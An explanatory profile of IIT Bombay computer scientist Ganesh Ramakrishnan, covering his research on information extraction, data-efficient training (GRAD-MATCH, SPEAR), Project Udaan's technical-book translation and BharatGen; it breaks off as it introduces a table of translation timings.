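# Ganesh Ramakrishnan: career from IIT Bombay and IBM Research to BharatGen

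## Who is Ganesh Ramakrishnan, and what did he do before joining the faculty?

Ganesh Ramakrishnan is a professor of computer science at IIT Bombay, the Indian Institute of Technology in Mumbai, and the founding director of BharatGen, which builds AI models for India's languages with government money. BharatGen began in 2024 as a programme led from IIT Bombay; Kanchwala, in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*, now describes it as a company. In outline, his career runs as follows:

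- BTech and PhD in computer science, both at IIT Bombay, the PhD in 2004
- after the PhD, research staff member at IBM's India Research Lab
- 2009: return to IIT Bombay as assistant professor
- 2019: full professor
- 2024: launch of BharatGen

Most of these dates come from Analytics India Magazine, a technology publisher that also runs AI conferences and publishes speaker biographies. Its 2026 speaker page, *Ganesh Ramakrishnan*, repeats the 2004 and 2009 dates, but the two biographies hardly count as independent sources because they share a publisher. The BTech and the IBM job title come from a profile on the education site Riseupp, *AI Innovation and Digital Transformation Leader at IIT Bombay*, which gives no year for the BTech.

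The CSAuthors bibliography *Ganesh Ramakrishnan* has a category for doctoral theses but lists none for him, so it doesn't give his thesis's title or exact year. It does list a 1994 paper on design-automation software, but that looks like a namesake's, since the next entries are from 2003. His supervisor may have been Pushpak Bhattacharyya, a language-processing researcher at IIT Bombay, or Soumen Chakrabarti, who works on web search and had taught there since 1999, or both. The evidence for this is only co-authorship. *Ganesh Ramakrishnan* on dblp, the main computer science bibliography, lists six papers he wrote with Bhattacharyya from 2003 to 2005, one of them also with Chakrabarti. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's *Soumen Chakrabarti* lists three doctoral students and Ramakrishnan is not one of them, but this is weak evidence because the project depends on what people send in.

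### Languages with little data

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that analyses, translates or generates human language. Much of Ramakrishnan's early work was in information extraction, the part of NLP that turns free text into structured facts. Given the sentence "Infosys hired Meera Rao in Pune", a program should mark Infosys as an organisation, Meera Rao as a person and Pune as a place. A database can then store the hiring as a row.

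In the early 2000s, people built such programs in roughly two ways. They wrote the rules by hand, or they labelled thousands of sentences by hand and used a learning algorithm to find the pattern. Labelling suited English, which had labelled collections and plenty of people making more, but it suited Indian languages badly because the work had to be repeated for each one. Labelled Hindi sentences are little help with Tamil, which has a different script and grammar. According to a thesis summary on the blog of IIIT Hyderabad, an Indian computing institute, there are more than 6,500 "resource-poor" languages, and each would need the same expertise, expense and large datasets.

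The gap outlasted the methods of that period. In *INDIC QA BENCHMARK* (2025), Singh, Kumar and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, tested multilingual language models on questions in 11 Indian languages. The models did poorly in the languages with the least data, which the team attributed to a strong English bias in the training text. Translating the input into English, answering in English and translating the answer back worked better.

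### Learning to answer questions

Question-answering systems in the early 2000s had to search a large body of text for the passage that answered a short factual question. Researchers compared their systems at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation run by the US standards agency. Many of the leading teams relied on manual work, building ontologies (maps of concepts and their relations), sorting questions into types (in some cases as many as 80), and carefully tuning their ranking formulas.

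In *Is question answering an acquired skill?* (2004), Ramakrishnan, Chakrabarti, Deepa Paranjpe and Bhattacharyya tried to get a program to learn much of this from questions paired with their answers. They built the system in a few person-months from ready-made parts: a part-of-speech tagger, a shallow parser (which groups words into phrases), a lexical network (a database of words linked by meaning) and some standard learning algorithms.

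Their main idea was to treat a question as what remains of a database query. If a table of distances existed, one could answer "How far is Hamburg from Munich?" by looking up the "distance" column in the row for those two cities. The question contains both parts of that query. "Hamburg" and "Munich" identify the row. The team called such words selectors, and they are likely to appear almost unchanged in any passage that answers the question. "How far" corresponds to the column and is a clue to the answer type. It probably won't appear in the passage, which will instead contain a distance such as "nearly 800 kilometres".

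Question-answer pairs are useful for learning this distinction because each pair shows which question words reappear in the answer and which are replaced by something more specific. The trained system identifies the selectors and type clues in a new question and uses both to score candidate passages. A passage that mentions Hamburg and Munich but gives no distance should score lower than one that also gives a distance.

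Chakrabarti took the idea further with two other colleagues, Puniyani and Das, in *Optimizing Scoring Functions and Indexes for Proximity Search in Type-annotated Corpora*. They used the same pair of cities as their example query and learned the scoring formula itself from data. In their version, a candidate's score depends on which selectors lie near it, how far away they are and how often each occurs in the whole collection.

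The 2004 team reported its result as a mean reciprocal rank. Each question scores 1 divided by the rank of the first correct passage, so first place scores 1, second place 1/2 and fifth place 1/5, and the system's score is the average over all questions. Three questions with those ranks would average about 0.57. On TREC data the system's score compared well with the best of recent years, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues were comparing it with other teams' earlier scores, which is a looser comparison than a win in the same year's contest. A system trained on one collection also worked on another.

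Part of the saving in labour came from using the tagger, parser and lexical network that other people had already built for English. Few Indian languages had all three in 2004, and a team starting on Marathi or Assamese would have had to build them first.

Ramakrishnan continued this line of research after he left the university. He still gave IBM as his affiliation in 2009, on the handbook chapter *Question Answering Using Word Associations* (Ramakrishnan and Bhattacharyya, 2009).

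### Finding names with a search index

At IBM's India Research Lab, which had an address at IIT Delhi, Ramakrishnan worked on extracting information from text at a scale where running time was the obstacle. He and two colleagues worked on entity annotation, which means attaching a label such as "person" or "organisation" to a stretch of words.

*Entity Annotation based on Inverse Index Operations* (Ramakrishnan, Balakrishnan and Joshi, 2006) starts from the standard method of annotating entities at the time, in which a program opens each document in turn and runs its rules over the words. The work grows with the total number of words, so processing millions of documents can take hours or days even with a large server farm. Adding a rule means running the program through the entire collection again.

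Their alternative was to work on the search index without opening the documents. An inverse index, like the index at the back of a book, lists the places where each distinct word occurs. Search engines build one anyway. In the IBM version, each entry in a list held a sentence number and the positions where the word began and ended.

Most of the processing consists of three operations on such lists. Merging two lists gives every entry that appears in either. A parallel intersection keeps the entries that appear in both, such as words that are capitalised and also in a dictionary of locations. A consecutive intersection keeps the cases where an entry from one list comes directly before an entry from the other in the same sentence.

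Suppose the collection has two sentences, "Yesterday Dr. Rao met Mr. Mehta" and "Trains to Pune ran late", and the rule is that a capitalised word straight after a title is a person's name. Counting titles separately from other capitalised words, the lists look like this:

| List | Entries (sentence, word position) |
|---|---|
| "Dr." | (1, 2) |
| "Mr." | (1, 5) |
| Titles, from merging the two lists above | (1, 2), (1, 5) |
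| Capitalised words | (1, 1), (1, 3), (1, 6), (2, 1), (2, 3) |
| Title directly before a capitalised word | (1, 2–3), (1, 5–6) |

The last row contains "Dr. Rao" and "Mr. Mehta", and the program labels the second word of each pair as a name. It leaves out "Yesterday", "Trains" and "Pune" because no title comes before them. The rule the IBM team used also accepted several capitalised words in a row, so it would match "Dr. Anil Rao".

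Some of the saving comes from the list of capitalised words. The program checks each distinct word for a capital letter only once, even if the word occurs thousands of times, and then merges the lists of those that pass. More comes from the consecutive intersection when one list is much shorter than the other, because the program can jump through the long list in doubling steps and finish with a binary search. With a short list of M entries and a long one of N, the worst case is about 2M(log₂(N/M) + 1) steps. For 1,000 titles and 1,024,000 capitalised words, that is 22,000 steps, compared with about a million to read both lists in full.

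Longer rules break down into the same operations. The team's method handles any rule written as a regular expression, a formal pattern with optional parts, alternatives and repeats. Their program turns the pattern into a graph with single words or basic types at the bottom. The graph has a consecutive intersection where one item must follow another, and a merge where the pattern allows alternatives. The program works up the graph to produce a single list of every match in the collection. The method doesn't cover annotators that can't be reduced to such patterns, including many statistical ones.

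Using the index can take more work than scanning the text. In a toy case that Ramakrishnan and colleagues worked out, the "words" are the 26 letters and the rule looks for the five vowels. If f is the share of the text that matches, scanning takes (1 + f) / (2f log₂ 5) times as much work as using the index, so the index takes less work only when f is below about 0.27. The method suits names and dates because they normally make up a far smaller share of a text.

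They compared their program with GATE, a widely used annotation system that processes documents one at a time. They used two collections, one of 2.3 gigabytes of email from the energy company Enron and the other of 93 megabytes of Reuters news and newsgroup posts. They wrote two rules each for people, organisations, locations and dates, and later added a third for each.

| Collection and rules | GATE | Index | Speed-up |
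|---|---|---|---|
| Enron, first 8 rules | 83 min | 6.2 min | 13 times |
| Reuters and newsgroups, first 8 rules | 12.5 min | 1.5 min | 8 times |
| Enron, 4 added rules | 25 min | 1 min | 24 times |
| Reuters and newsgroups, 4 added rules | 11 min | 18 sec | 37 times |

Added rules gain more because the program can reuse lists it has already made, such as the one for capitalised words. The bigger collection had the bigger speed-up, as the team pointed out, but only for the first eight rules; for the added rules, the smaller collection did. The index timings cover only making and combining the lists for entity types, not building the original word index. That is fair for a company that already has a search engine, but anyone starting from raw text would have to add that time. The team measured only time, not how many names the rules missed or got wrong.

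The patent application *Annotating token sequences within documents* covers the same method, and in 2008 Ramakrishnan published a further paper on optimising it. The list operations would work in any language, but the example rule relies on capital letters, which Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, does not have.

### Imperfect labels and logical rules

Two smaller strands of his work from these years are closer to what he did later. In 2005, he, Krishna Prasad Chitrapura, Raghu Krishnapuram and Bhattacharyya presented *A model for handling approximate, noisy or incomplete labeling in text classification* at the machine learning conference ICML. Text classification means sorting documents into categories, and the usual methods treat the training labels as correct and complete. A method that tolerates bad labels lets a team use cheaper ones, which matters most when the team can't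 afford careful labelling.

The other strand was inductive logic programming (ILP), which learns logical rules from examples and stated background knowledge. Ramakrishnan applied it to word-sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which meaning a word has in a given sentence. He had already published on that task with Bhattacharyya in 2003 and 2004. For "bank", the examples would be sentences with the right meaning marked, and the background knowledge might include which verb governs the word and which words stand near it. ILP could then produce a rule that a person can read and correct, such as "if 'bank' is the object of 'rob', it means the financial kind".

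In 2007 he entered two such systems, USP-IBM-1 and USP-IBM-2, in SemEval, an international evaluation of programs that work out meaning. IIT Gandhinagar's *Ganesh Ramakrishnan* lists his partners as Lucia Specia, Maria das Graças Volpe Nunes and Ashwin Srinivasan. ILP was a regular part of his research in this period, and between 2006 and 2009 he published six papers that had the method in the title or appeared at the field's conference.

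The question-answering system and the IBM annotator had both run on English text, and no title in his bibliography before 2009 mentions an Indian language. The first that does is a paper on "Data Hungry Indian Languages", written with Anup Patel and Bhattacharyya and published the year he returned to IIT Bombay. The three used the logical rules Ramakrishnan had applied to word senses to find names in text, and a linguist's knowledge helped make up for the shortage of data.

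## What has he worked on at IIT Bombay, and with whom?

After joining the IIT Bombay faculty in 2009, Ramakrishnan continued his IBM work on finding names in large amounts of text and on learning logical rules. From about 2018, more and more of his papers were about training models with less data. He wrote most of them with students and with researchers elsewhere, and it is often unclear which of the students he supervised. He did supervise Rohit Saluja, whose doctoral thesis, *Robust Multilingual OCR* (2020), lists Ramakrishnan as a supervisor together with Parag Chaudhuri of IIT Bombay and Mark Carman of Monash University in Australia.

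### Linking names to Wikipedia

Ramakrishnan worked with Soumen Chakrabarti, his co-author from the question-answering work, and others on *Collective annotation of Wikipedia entities in web text* (Kulkarni, Singh and colleagues, 2009). The team tried to link each name on a web page to the right Wikipedia article, for example by working out whether "Java" meant the island or the programming language. Earlier systems had mostly taken the names one by one and compared the words around each with the candidate articles. The team also assumed that a coherent page is about one topic or a few related ones, so the chosen articles should be related to each other.

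Suppose a page mentions "Java" and "Python", and the nearby words fit the island and the snake slightly better (0.5 each) than the programming languages (0.4 each). Matching each name separately selects the island and the snake, for a total of 1.0. Adding 0.3 whenever two chosen articles are related selects the two programming languages instead, because they score 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 1.1.

The difficulty is the number of combinations. Thirty names with five candidates each give 5³⁰, or about 9 × 10²⁰, and the team showed that finding the best combination is NP-hard, which means no known method does it quickly in every case. They used approximate methods instead, one of which starts from a guess and changes links as long as the score improves. Another solves an easier version of the problem that allows fractional answers, then rounds them. On more than a hundred hand-annotated pages containing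 tens of thousands of names, these methods did significantly better than the recent systems the team compared them with.

Ramakrishnan later worked on making this fast enough for the whole web. In a talk on Microsoft's site, *Scaling up Extraction Over Entities (and Relations)*, he reported fitting the models for millions of Wikipedia-style entities into 1.15 gigabytes of memory and processing each name in about 0.6 milliseconds on one processor core. At thirty names a page, a billion pages would take about 5,000 core-hours.

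### Rules that people can read and edit

His other line of work was inductive logic programming. In 2010 he co-wrote a paper on BET, a software workbench for it. According to his edX biography, the name stands for "Background + Example = Theory", which is a fair summary of the method. A tiny case:

- Background: "Meera" and "Anil" are on a list of first names, "Rao" and "Mehta" are on a list of surnames, all four words begin with a capital, and "Anil" has four letters.
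- Examples: "Meera Rao" and "Anil Mehta" are people.
- Theory: a capitalised first name directly followed by a capitalised surname is a person.

The program reaches the theory by keeping what is true of both examples and dropping the rest, such as the four letters in "Anil". The result is the most specific rule that covers both.

In *Towards Efficient Named-Entity Rule Induction for Customizability* (2012), Nagesh, Ramakrishnan and colleagues applied this to a practical problem at IBM. Companies like rule-based name finders because an employee can see which rule caused a mistake and change it, but writing the rules takes weeks. The team, which included Laura Chiticariu and Rajasekar Krishnamurthy of IBM's Almaden laboratory, produced rules in the language of SystemT, IBM's extraction system. Ajay Nagesh was at the IITB-Monash Research Academy, which runs a joint doctoral programme, but the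 paper doesn't identify his supervisor.

Their program first groups similar examples, putting "Mark Waugh" with "Mark Twain" but "M. Waugh" in a different group, and generalises each group into rules. It then learns which rules should cancel others. For example, one rule accepts a first name plus surname as a person only if the words don't overlap with a place name, so it rejects "Prince William" in "Prince William Sound".

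They compared the rules with ones IBM staff wrote by hand, testing both on Reuters news stories. Precision is the share of marked names that are correct, recall is the share of real names that the rules find, and F combines the two.

| Rules | Precision | Recall | F |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, learned | 88.0% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| General, hand-written | 75.9% | 54.6% | 63.5% |
| Customised for the news stories, learned | 87.3% | 57.0% | 68.9% |
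| Customised for the news stories, hand-written | 93.5% | 89.6% | 91.5% |

The learned rules made few mistakes, but the general set found only 5.9% of organisations. The rules took about an hour to produce, though, and the team wanted a first draft for a person to improve. High precision and low recall seem a reasonable starting point for that.

To keep the rules readable, the team barred the program from using, say, an organisation pattern as positive evidence for a person, because a human editor would find that baffling. For the general rules, this halved their measure of complexity but lowered F from 57.4% to 53.3%. The complexity measure is crude, as Nagesh and colleagues admitted. It counts rules and their inputs, so the learned rules scored as much simpler than the hand-written ones, although people generally find the hand-written ones easier to follow because they group similar cases.

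### DECILE and choosing what to train on

DECILE is a collection of open-source tools for machine learning where data, labels or computing power are scarce. Ramakrishnan's main partner in it is Rishabh Iyer of the University of Texas at Dallas. They had worked together by 2015, when *Summarization of Multi-Document Topic Hierarchies using Submodular Mixtures* (Bairi, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) used submodular functions, which also appear in much of the later work. A submodular function scores a set, and an item adds less to the score the more the set already contains. A tenth photo of the same cat adds less than the first, so picking photos by such a score favours variety.

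The best-known DECILE method is GRAD-MATCH, which Killamsetty, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2021) built to shorten training. Krishnateja Killamsetty worked with Iyer in Dallas, and Durga Sivasubramanian and Abir De were at IIT Bombay with Ramakrishnan.

A model learns by making many small changes to its parameters. For each training example, the gradient records how a small change in each parameter would change the model's error on that example. Ordinary training adds up the gradients of all the examples, over and over, and that is where most of the computing time goes. GRAD-MATCH looks for a small subset of examples, and a weight for each, so that the weighted sum comes close to the full one. Write X for the subset, wᵢ for the weight of example i, ∇Lᵢ for its gradient and ∇L for the gradient of the whole set. The method then minimises

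‖ Σ wᵢ∇Lᵢ − ∇L ‖ + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the examples in X, and X may contain at most k examples. The first term is the distance between the two gradients. The second discourages very large weights, so that training doesn't hang on a few examples.

For example, suppose a model has two parameters and four examples, with gradients (2, 0), (2, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), which add up to (4, 2). If k is 2 and we ignore the second term, the best choice is one example of each kind, each with weight 2. Since 2 × (2, 0) + 2 × (0, 1) = (4, 2), half the data gives exactly the same update. Choosing the two examples with the largest gradients would give (4, 0) at best and leave the second parameter unchanged.

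With thousands of examples, nobody can try every subset. GRAD-MATCH uses a procedure called orthogonal matching pursuit:

1. Start with no examples, so the whole gradient is still unexplained.
2. Add the example whose gradient lines up best with the unexplained part.
3. Recalculate all the weights and see what remains unexplained.
4. Repeat until the subset is full or the remainder is small enough.

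In the toy case, it first picks a (2, 0), which leaves (0, 2), and then picks a (0, 1). The best subset changes as the model learns, so the program repeats the selection, but only once every several passes because choosing takes time.

There is also a theoretical reason to minimise this particular distance. Killamsetty and colleagues proved that, after T steps, the gap between the best loss reached and the lowest possible one is at most Dσ/√T + D × (average gradient error), where D limits the size of the parameters and σ how steep the loss can be. More training shrinks the first term but not the second, so a badly chosen subset does lasting damage. The proof covers convex losses, which have a single valley, and deep networks don't have those. For deep networks the case rests on experiments, mostly with ResNet-18, a standard image classifier:

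| Image collection and share of data used | Speed-up | Energy saving | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 10% | 7.0 times | 6.4 times | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 30% | 3.1 times | 3.0 times | 0.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 30%, longer training | 2.7 times | 2.5 times | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | 3.1 times | 2.8 times | 0.7% |
| ImageNet, 30% | 3.2 times | 3.1 times | 1.3% |

The third row is probably the most useful in practice, since it loses a little of the speed but recovers all of the accuracy.

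In *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection*, Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) ran GRAD-MATCH on CIFAR-10 again and got smaller speed-ups than first reported, 4.3 times with 10% of the data and 1.95 times with 30%. Ramakrishnan co-wrote this paper, so the lower figures don't come from a rival. Speed-ups depend on hardware and settings, and the two papers agree on CIFAR-100 with 30% of the data.

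Outsiders have raised other problems. *KAKURENBO* (2023), a paper on a different way of skipping training examples, calls GRAD-MATCH impractical when training is spread over many machines, because the machines would have to keep exchanging gradients. Killamsetty and colleagues had aimed at single-GPU training, which they thought more realistic for small companies and university labs, but large models need many machines. Ramakrishnan's group already had a partial answer. In *Partitioned Gradient Matching-based Data Subset Selection for Compute-Efficient Robust ASR Training*, Mittal, Sivasubramanian and colleagues (2022) split the matching into parts that can run separately and trained speech recognisers three to six times faster, with word error rates less than one percentage point apart. A survey, *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (2025), objects that matching the training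 gradient helps with new data only indirectly. GRAD-MATCH can match the gradient of a separate validation set instead, which should help, but only if a clean one exists.

Since GRAD-MATCH, the group has moved on to language models. *INGENIOUS* (Renduchintala, Killamsetty and colleagues, 2023) pre-trained BERT, BioBERT and GPT-2 on representative parts of their training text, and the models reached up to about 99% of the performance of full training. *SMART* (Renduchintala, Bhatia and Ramakrishnan, 2024) used a submodular function to decide how much of each task to include when training a model to follow instructions. For speech, *DITTO* (Kothawade, Mekala and colleagues, 2023) picked recordings that resembled a target accent, and needed a third to a fifth as much labelled speech as other selection methods for the same improvement. Preethi Jyothi, who often works with Ramakrishnan on speech,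 worked on both speech papers.

The 2025 method from Chanda and colleagues switches between several rules for selecting training data as training runs, some favoring typical examples and others variety. For each batch, the program either tries a rule at random or uses the one whose picks should most reduce the error on held-out data. On CIFAR-100, it used the variety rules more as training went on. With 10% of the data, it reached 73.6% accuracy and ran 9.2 times as fast as full training, while GRAD-MATCH reached 68.3% and ran 6.9 times as fast. On CIFAR-10 with half the data, both methods had the same accuracy. The team also fine-tuned two language models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, on computers that BharatGen provided. Both models date from 2023, so the gains may not carry over to current ones.

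### Labels from imperfect rules

SPEAR, another DECILE tool, addresses the cost of labelling. It is a Python library that brings together several methods for labelling text with rules that are often wrong (Abhishek, Ingole and colleagues, 2021). This approach is called data programming, and the team used an earlier system, Snorkel, as a model. A person writes short rules, each of which votes for a label or abstains. The program then combines the votes into one label per text and trains a classifier on the result.

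Suppose the task is to find spam, and a message reads "Are you free for the prize-giving at 6? Call me on 555 0123". Three rules vote on it:

| Rule | Vote | How often the rule is right |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "free" or "prize" | Spam | 60% |
| Contains a phone number | Spam | 60% |
| Contains "are you" | Not spam | 90% |

A simple majority vote labels this message spam, but the third rule is much more reliable than the other two. If half of all messages are spam and the rules' errors are independent, the odds of spam are (60/40) × (60/40) × (10/90) = 0.25, or one to four, so the message is 80% likely to be genuine. Without the phone number, the second rule would have abstained and the odds of spam would have been even lower.

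In practice, nobody knows the percentages in the last column for certain. CAGE, a method in SPEAR that Ramakrishnan developed with Oishik Chatterjee and Sunita Sarawagi, lets the user supply a rough guess for each rule. This keeps the program from settling on a silly answer when it has no labelled examples. CAGE also accepts rules that give a score, so a rule looking for "free" can also respond to "complimentary".

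Another method trains the vote-combiner and the classifier together, and picks which few texts a person should label by hand. *Semi-Supervised Data Programming with Subset Selection* (Maheshwari, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the approach with 1,000 artificial data points in three classes and 15 weak rules. With 1% of the points labelled, a classifier trained on those alone had an F score of 0.349, and the rules with the same labels scored 0.28. Training on everything together did far better than either. The example is artificial, but it shows why a team might use rules that look useless by themselves.

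Soon after, Project Udaan used SPEAR to turn a translator's corrections into suggestions for the rest of a book, and Mumbai's city health department used it to predict patients' COVID-19 status for preliminary diagnosis. Abhishek and colleagues gave no accuracy figures for either use.

Since then the group has tried to avoid writing the rules by hand. In *FAIR*, Bajpai, Maheshwari and colleagues (2024) used a program to generate many rules from a small labelled set, then kept a subset that was accurate, covered many texts and had few conflicts. In *ARISE*, Yaswanth M, Singh and colleagues (2025) alternated between generating rules and generating artificial training texts, filtered both, and found that the rules also helped when a language model did the classifying. This resembles the rule learning of 2012, with a language model in place of IBM's extraction system.

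### Search, scanned books, video and health

His edX biography credits him with significant contributions to Sandhan, a search engine for Indian languages, without specifying which parts he built. His publications from 2012 include papers on building a multilingual search index and on tracking errors in a search engine.

Saluja's subject was the correction of scanned books. Optical character recognition (OCR) turns a picture of a page into text. On nearly 100,000 words from Indian-language documents, Saluja found that existing systems got 20 to 50% wrong. A spelling checker doesn't help much, because these languages join words together and a dictionary can't list every combination. His tool, OpenOCRCorrect, splits joined words by the rules of the language, compares the output of two OCR systems, and learns from each correction which letters the software tends to confuse. IIT Mandi's *School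 of Computing and Electrical Engineering*, where Saluja later took a post, reports that IIT Bombay was still using the work two years after the thesis. The group also built a public collection of about 218,000 Sanskrit sentences for training such correctors, from 30 books, some of them 18 centuries old (Maheshwari, Singh and colleagues, 2022).

The video work began with security cameras. *Contactless Surveillance*, an article in IIT Bombay's student magazine Insight, describes Suraksha Vyuh, a system that a team of more than 15 people, including Ramakrishnan, developed through a start-up. The system analyses camera footage and raises an alert for events such as a masked face, an unusual object or tampering with the camera. During the pandemic, the institute used it to monitor the quarantine of more than 100 workers. A version for India's rural development ministry checks compliance and teaching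 quality in one of the ministry's programmes. The article gives no error rates, which are important for a system that monitors people.

In health, Ramakrishnan has been professor-in-charge of IIT Bombay's Koita Centre for Digital Health and a leader of the National Disease Modeling Consortium. According to Chanakya University's biography, *Prof. Ganesh Ramakrishnan*, this led to seats on two working bodies of the group that advises India's health ministry on immunisation, one of them as an expert in disease and economic modelling.

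### Checking a language model's facts

One of his recent papers, *Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025), presents a way to detect hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce in fluent text. A program checks a text by asking further questions about its key facts. If a model has written that a bridge opened in 1943, the program asks when the bridge opened. An answer of 1943 supports the claim, and a different year marks it as suspect. The program can question the same model or another one.

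The method needs no reference database and no access to the model's inner workings, so it suits people who use a commercial model over the internet. Existing methods for such users tend to need many paid calls to the model. The team reported that their method was more accurate than comparable ones and used fewer resources. It can miss errors that the models share, because if they have all learned the same wrong year, their answers will agree.

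### Honours

Ramakrishnan and Parag Chaudhuri won the 2017 IIT Bombay Impactful Research Award for the OCR correction framework, according to Saluja's own web page, *Rohit Saluja*. In 2022 Ramakrishnan received the Indian government's National Gold Award for eGovernance for video analytics in security and compliance, in the category for academic research on services to citizens, according to the Chanakya University biography. The biography also lists, without years, an IBM Faculty Award, the J.R. Isaac Chair at IIT Bombay and a departmental award for excellence in teaching.

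He has also held other named chairs. In the SPEAR paper he acknowledged support from IIT Bombay's Institute Chair Professorship, and in the 2025 paper with Chanda he acknowledged support from the Bank of Baroda Chair Professorship.

Analytics India Magazine, which is not an academic body, named him among the "AI Disruptors" in its AIM 100 list of 2024, as IIT Bombay reported on its alumni site. Pushpak Bhattacharyya was in the same category. The magazine also listed him as a speaker at its own Cypher conference in 2025 and 2026, so the honour is better evidence of his standing in the industry than of the quality of his research. He also met President Droupadi Murmu at a reception at Rashtrapati Bhavan, the Indian president's residence, where he was recognised for BharatGen, according to IIT Bombay's *Prof. Ganesh Ramakrishnan Honoured at Rashtrapati Bhavan*.

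## How does Project Udaan work, and what did it achieve?

Project Udaan is IIT Bombay's system for translating technical books into Indian languages with machine help. Engineering colleges in India teach mostly in English, from English textbooks, but many of their students went to school in another language. More than ten million students take the class 10 and 12 exams, and over 65% of them attend schools that don't teach in English, according to The Tribune's *A project to translate engineering books into Hindi, vernacular languages*.

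Ramakrishnan and his team launched Udaan on Hindi Day, 14 September 2021, after about seven years of work. They had begun by converting glossaries from India's Commission for Scientific and Technical Terminology (CSTT), which publishes official terms for many subjects, into a machine-readable form. With these glossaries, a translation can use the proper Hindi term instead of spelling out the English one in Hindi letters.

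Donations paid for the project. Punekar News' *‘Project Udaan,’ an AI-based translation software ecosystem* (2021) reported that the team aimed to translate 500 engineering texts into Hindi in one year and to cover 15 Indian languages in three years. Ramakrishnan said that Udaan could translate a technical book in less than one-sixth of the time a team of subject and language experts would need by hand. There was demand for the translations because 14 colleges in eight states were starting engineering degrees in regional languages that year.

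### From a scanned page to an edited book

Ayush Maheshwari, who did his PhD under Ramakrishnan from 2019, was a key member of the project. *UDAAN* (Maheshwari, Ravindran and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system works. For example, a mechanics textbook might contain the sentence "The speed of the shaft is constant". Hindi has several words for "speed", including *raphtār*, *gati* and *cāla*. Hindi physics textbooks normally use *cāla* for speed and *gati* for motion, so the translator wants to use *cāla* throughout the book.

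1. **Text recognition.** The user uploads a PDF or page images, and an open-source program called Tesseract turns them into text. Udaan carries pictures, tables and equations over into the translated document.
2. **Draft.** A translation model writes a Hindi version. The team trained it on 8.46 million pairs of English and Hindi sentences from a public collection. Most of these aren't about mechanics, so the model may well choose *raphtār*, an everyday word for the speed of a car.
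3. **Steering.** The user can choose from more than 100 subject dictionaries, in this case physics. As the model writes, its internal weights indicate which English word it is translating. When it reaches "speed", the program makes the dictionary's term more likely. It doesn't simply paste the term in.
4. **Post-editing.** The translator sees the original and the draft side by side and corrects the draft. If *raphtār* has slipped through, the translator changes it to *cāla* and saves the page. The program then lists the page's edits and offers to repeat each one on that page, on all the pages nobody has edited yet, or through the whole book.

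Udaan differs most from ordinary translation software in the last step. Ordinary software stores pairs of translated sentences and suggests them again when a similar sentence comes up. A book-wide replacement can introduce errors. If the translator changes *cāla* to *veg* (velocity), the word for "of" in front of it has to change from *kī* to *kā*, because *veg* is masculine. The team left for later work a way to make replacements that account for grammar and context. In the meantime, the translator can preview each change, and the program highlights the words it has replaced. A verifier and a proofreader can then check the translator's work.

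### Choosing the right term

A dictionary may list several translations for a word such as "speed". Udaan's steering drew on an earlier method, Leca, which accepts only one translation per term and picks at random if there are more. In *DICTDIS*, Maheshwari, Jyothi and Ramakrishnan (2022) gave the model all the candidates and trained it to choose one from the context, or none if they would make the sentence worse.

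Each time it writes a word, their model combines two sets of probabilities:

p = g × p(model) + (1 − g) × p(dictionary)

The first set is the translation model's own. The second depends on how well each dictionary candidate fits the sentence. The network also computes g, a number between 0 and 1, afresh for each word. With made-up probabilities and g = 0.6, "speed" might come out like this:

| Hindi word | Model | Dictionary | Combined |
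|---|---|---|---|
| *raphtār* | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| *cāla* | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| *gati* | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The model alone would have written *raphtār*, but the combined probabilities favour *cāla*.

The team tested this on sentences from an undergraduate aerospace textbook, where about two-thirds of the dictionary terms had more than one translation, and on a bank's annual report, where only about 15% did. They counted how often the expected term appeared and measured overlap with a human translation using BLEU, a score out of 100.

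| Method | Aerospace: terms | Aerospace: BLEU | Bank: terms | Bank: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dictionary | 81.6% | 42.9 | 77.1% | 33.1 |
| Leca | 75.6% | 32.6 | 91.7% | 28.5 |
| DictDis | 82.2% | 44.0 | 83.8% | 33.7 |

For the textbook, the dictionaries added only 0.6 percentage points even with the better method, and Leca did worse than using no dictionary. That is a concern for Udaan, which mainly translates textbooks and based its own steering on Leca. On the bank report, Leca got far more of the terms right, but its BLEU score fell. Steering seems to help most in subjects where each term has one agreed translation.

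### Making the missing dictionaries

Steering also needs a dictionary that covers the text's subject in the target language. In *LexGen*, which the ACL language-processing conference accepted in 2025, Maheshwari, Singh and colleagues (2024) tried to generate missing dictionary entries. They took 12,070 English terms and their Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Marathi, Odia and Tamil translations from CSTT's administrative, chemistry and biotechnology dictionaries, and trained a translation model on most of these pairs.

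They added a layer to the model that sends each word partly through a subject-specific channel and partly through a shared one:

output = g × W(subject) × input + (1 − g) × W(shared) × input

Each W is a table of learned weights, and g is again a number between 0 and 1. It should be close to 1 for a specialist word such as "titration", so that the model relies on what it has learned about chemistry, and close to 0 for an ordinary word such as "first".

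On held-out terms from the three subjects, LexGen's first suggestion matched the official translation 29 to 34% of the time, compared with 24 to 33% for the same model without the new layer. The team also tested LexGen on five subjects it hadn't trained on. Its suggestions had more letter sequences in common with the official terms than those of both rival translation models in civil engineering, computer science and geography, but not in broadcasting or psychology.

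Exact matching rejects some valid translations, because a term can have more than one. The team therefore asked experts to judge LexGen's top three suggestions in Punjabi and Malayalam, two languages missing from its dictionary training. The three included a valid translation for 97% of the Punjabi terms and 71% of the Malayalam ones. The plain model reached 95% and 68%, so most of this accuracy comes from the underlying translation model. Still, choosing from three suggestions should be much quicker for a terminologist than starting with a blank entry, at least in Punjabi.

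### How much time does it save?

Maheshwari and colleagues tested the whole tool with six people who were fluent in English and Hindi and had already used it to translate at least one document. They translated three-page documents into Hindi in three ways: typing from scratch in a word processor, correcting a machine draft in a word processor, and using Udaan. The table shows the average time in minutes, with the standard deviation (how much people differed) in brackets. The last two columns show the other two times divided by Udaan's.

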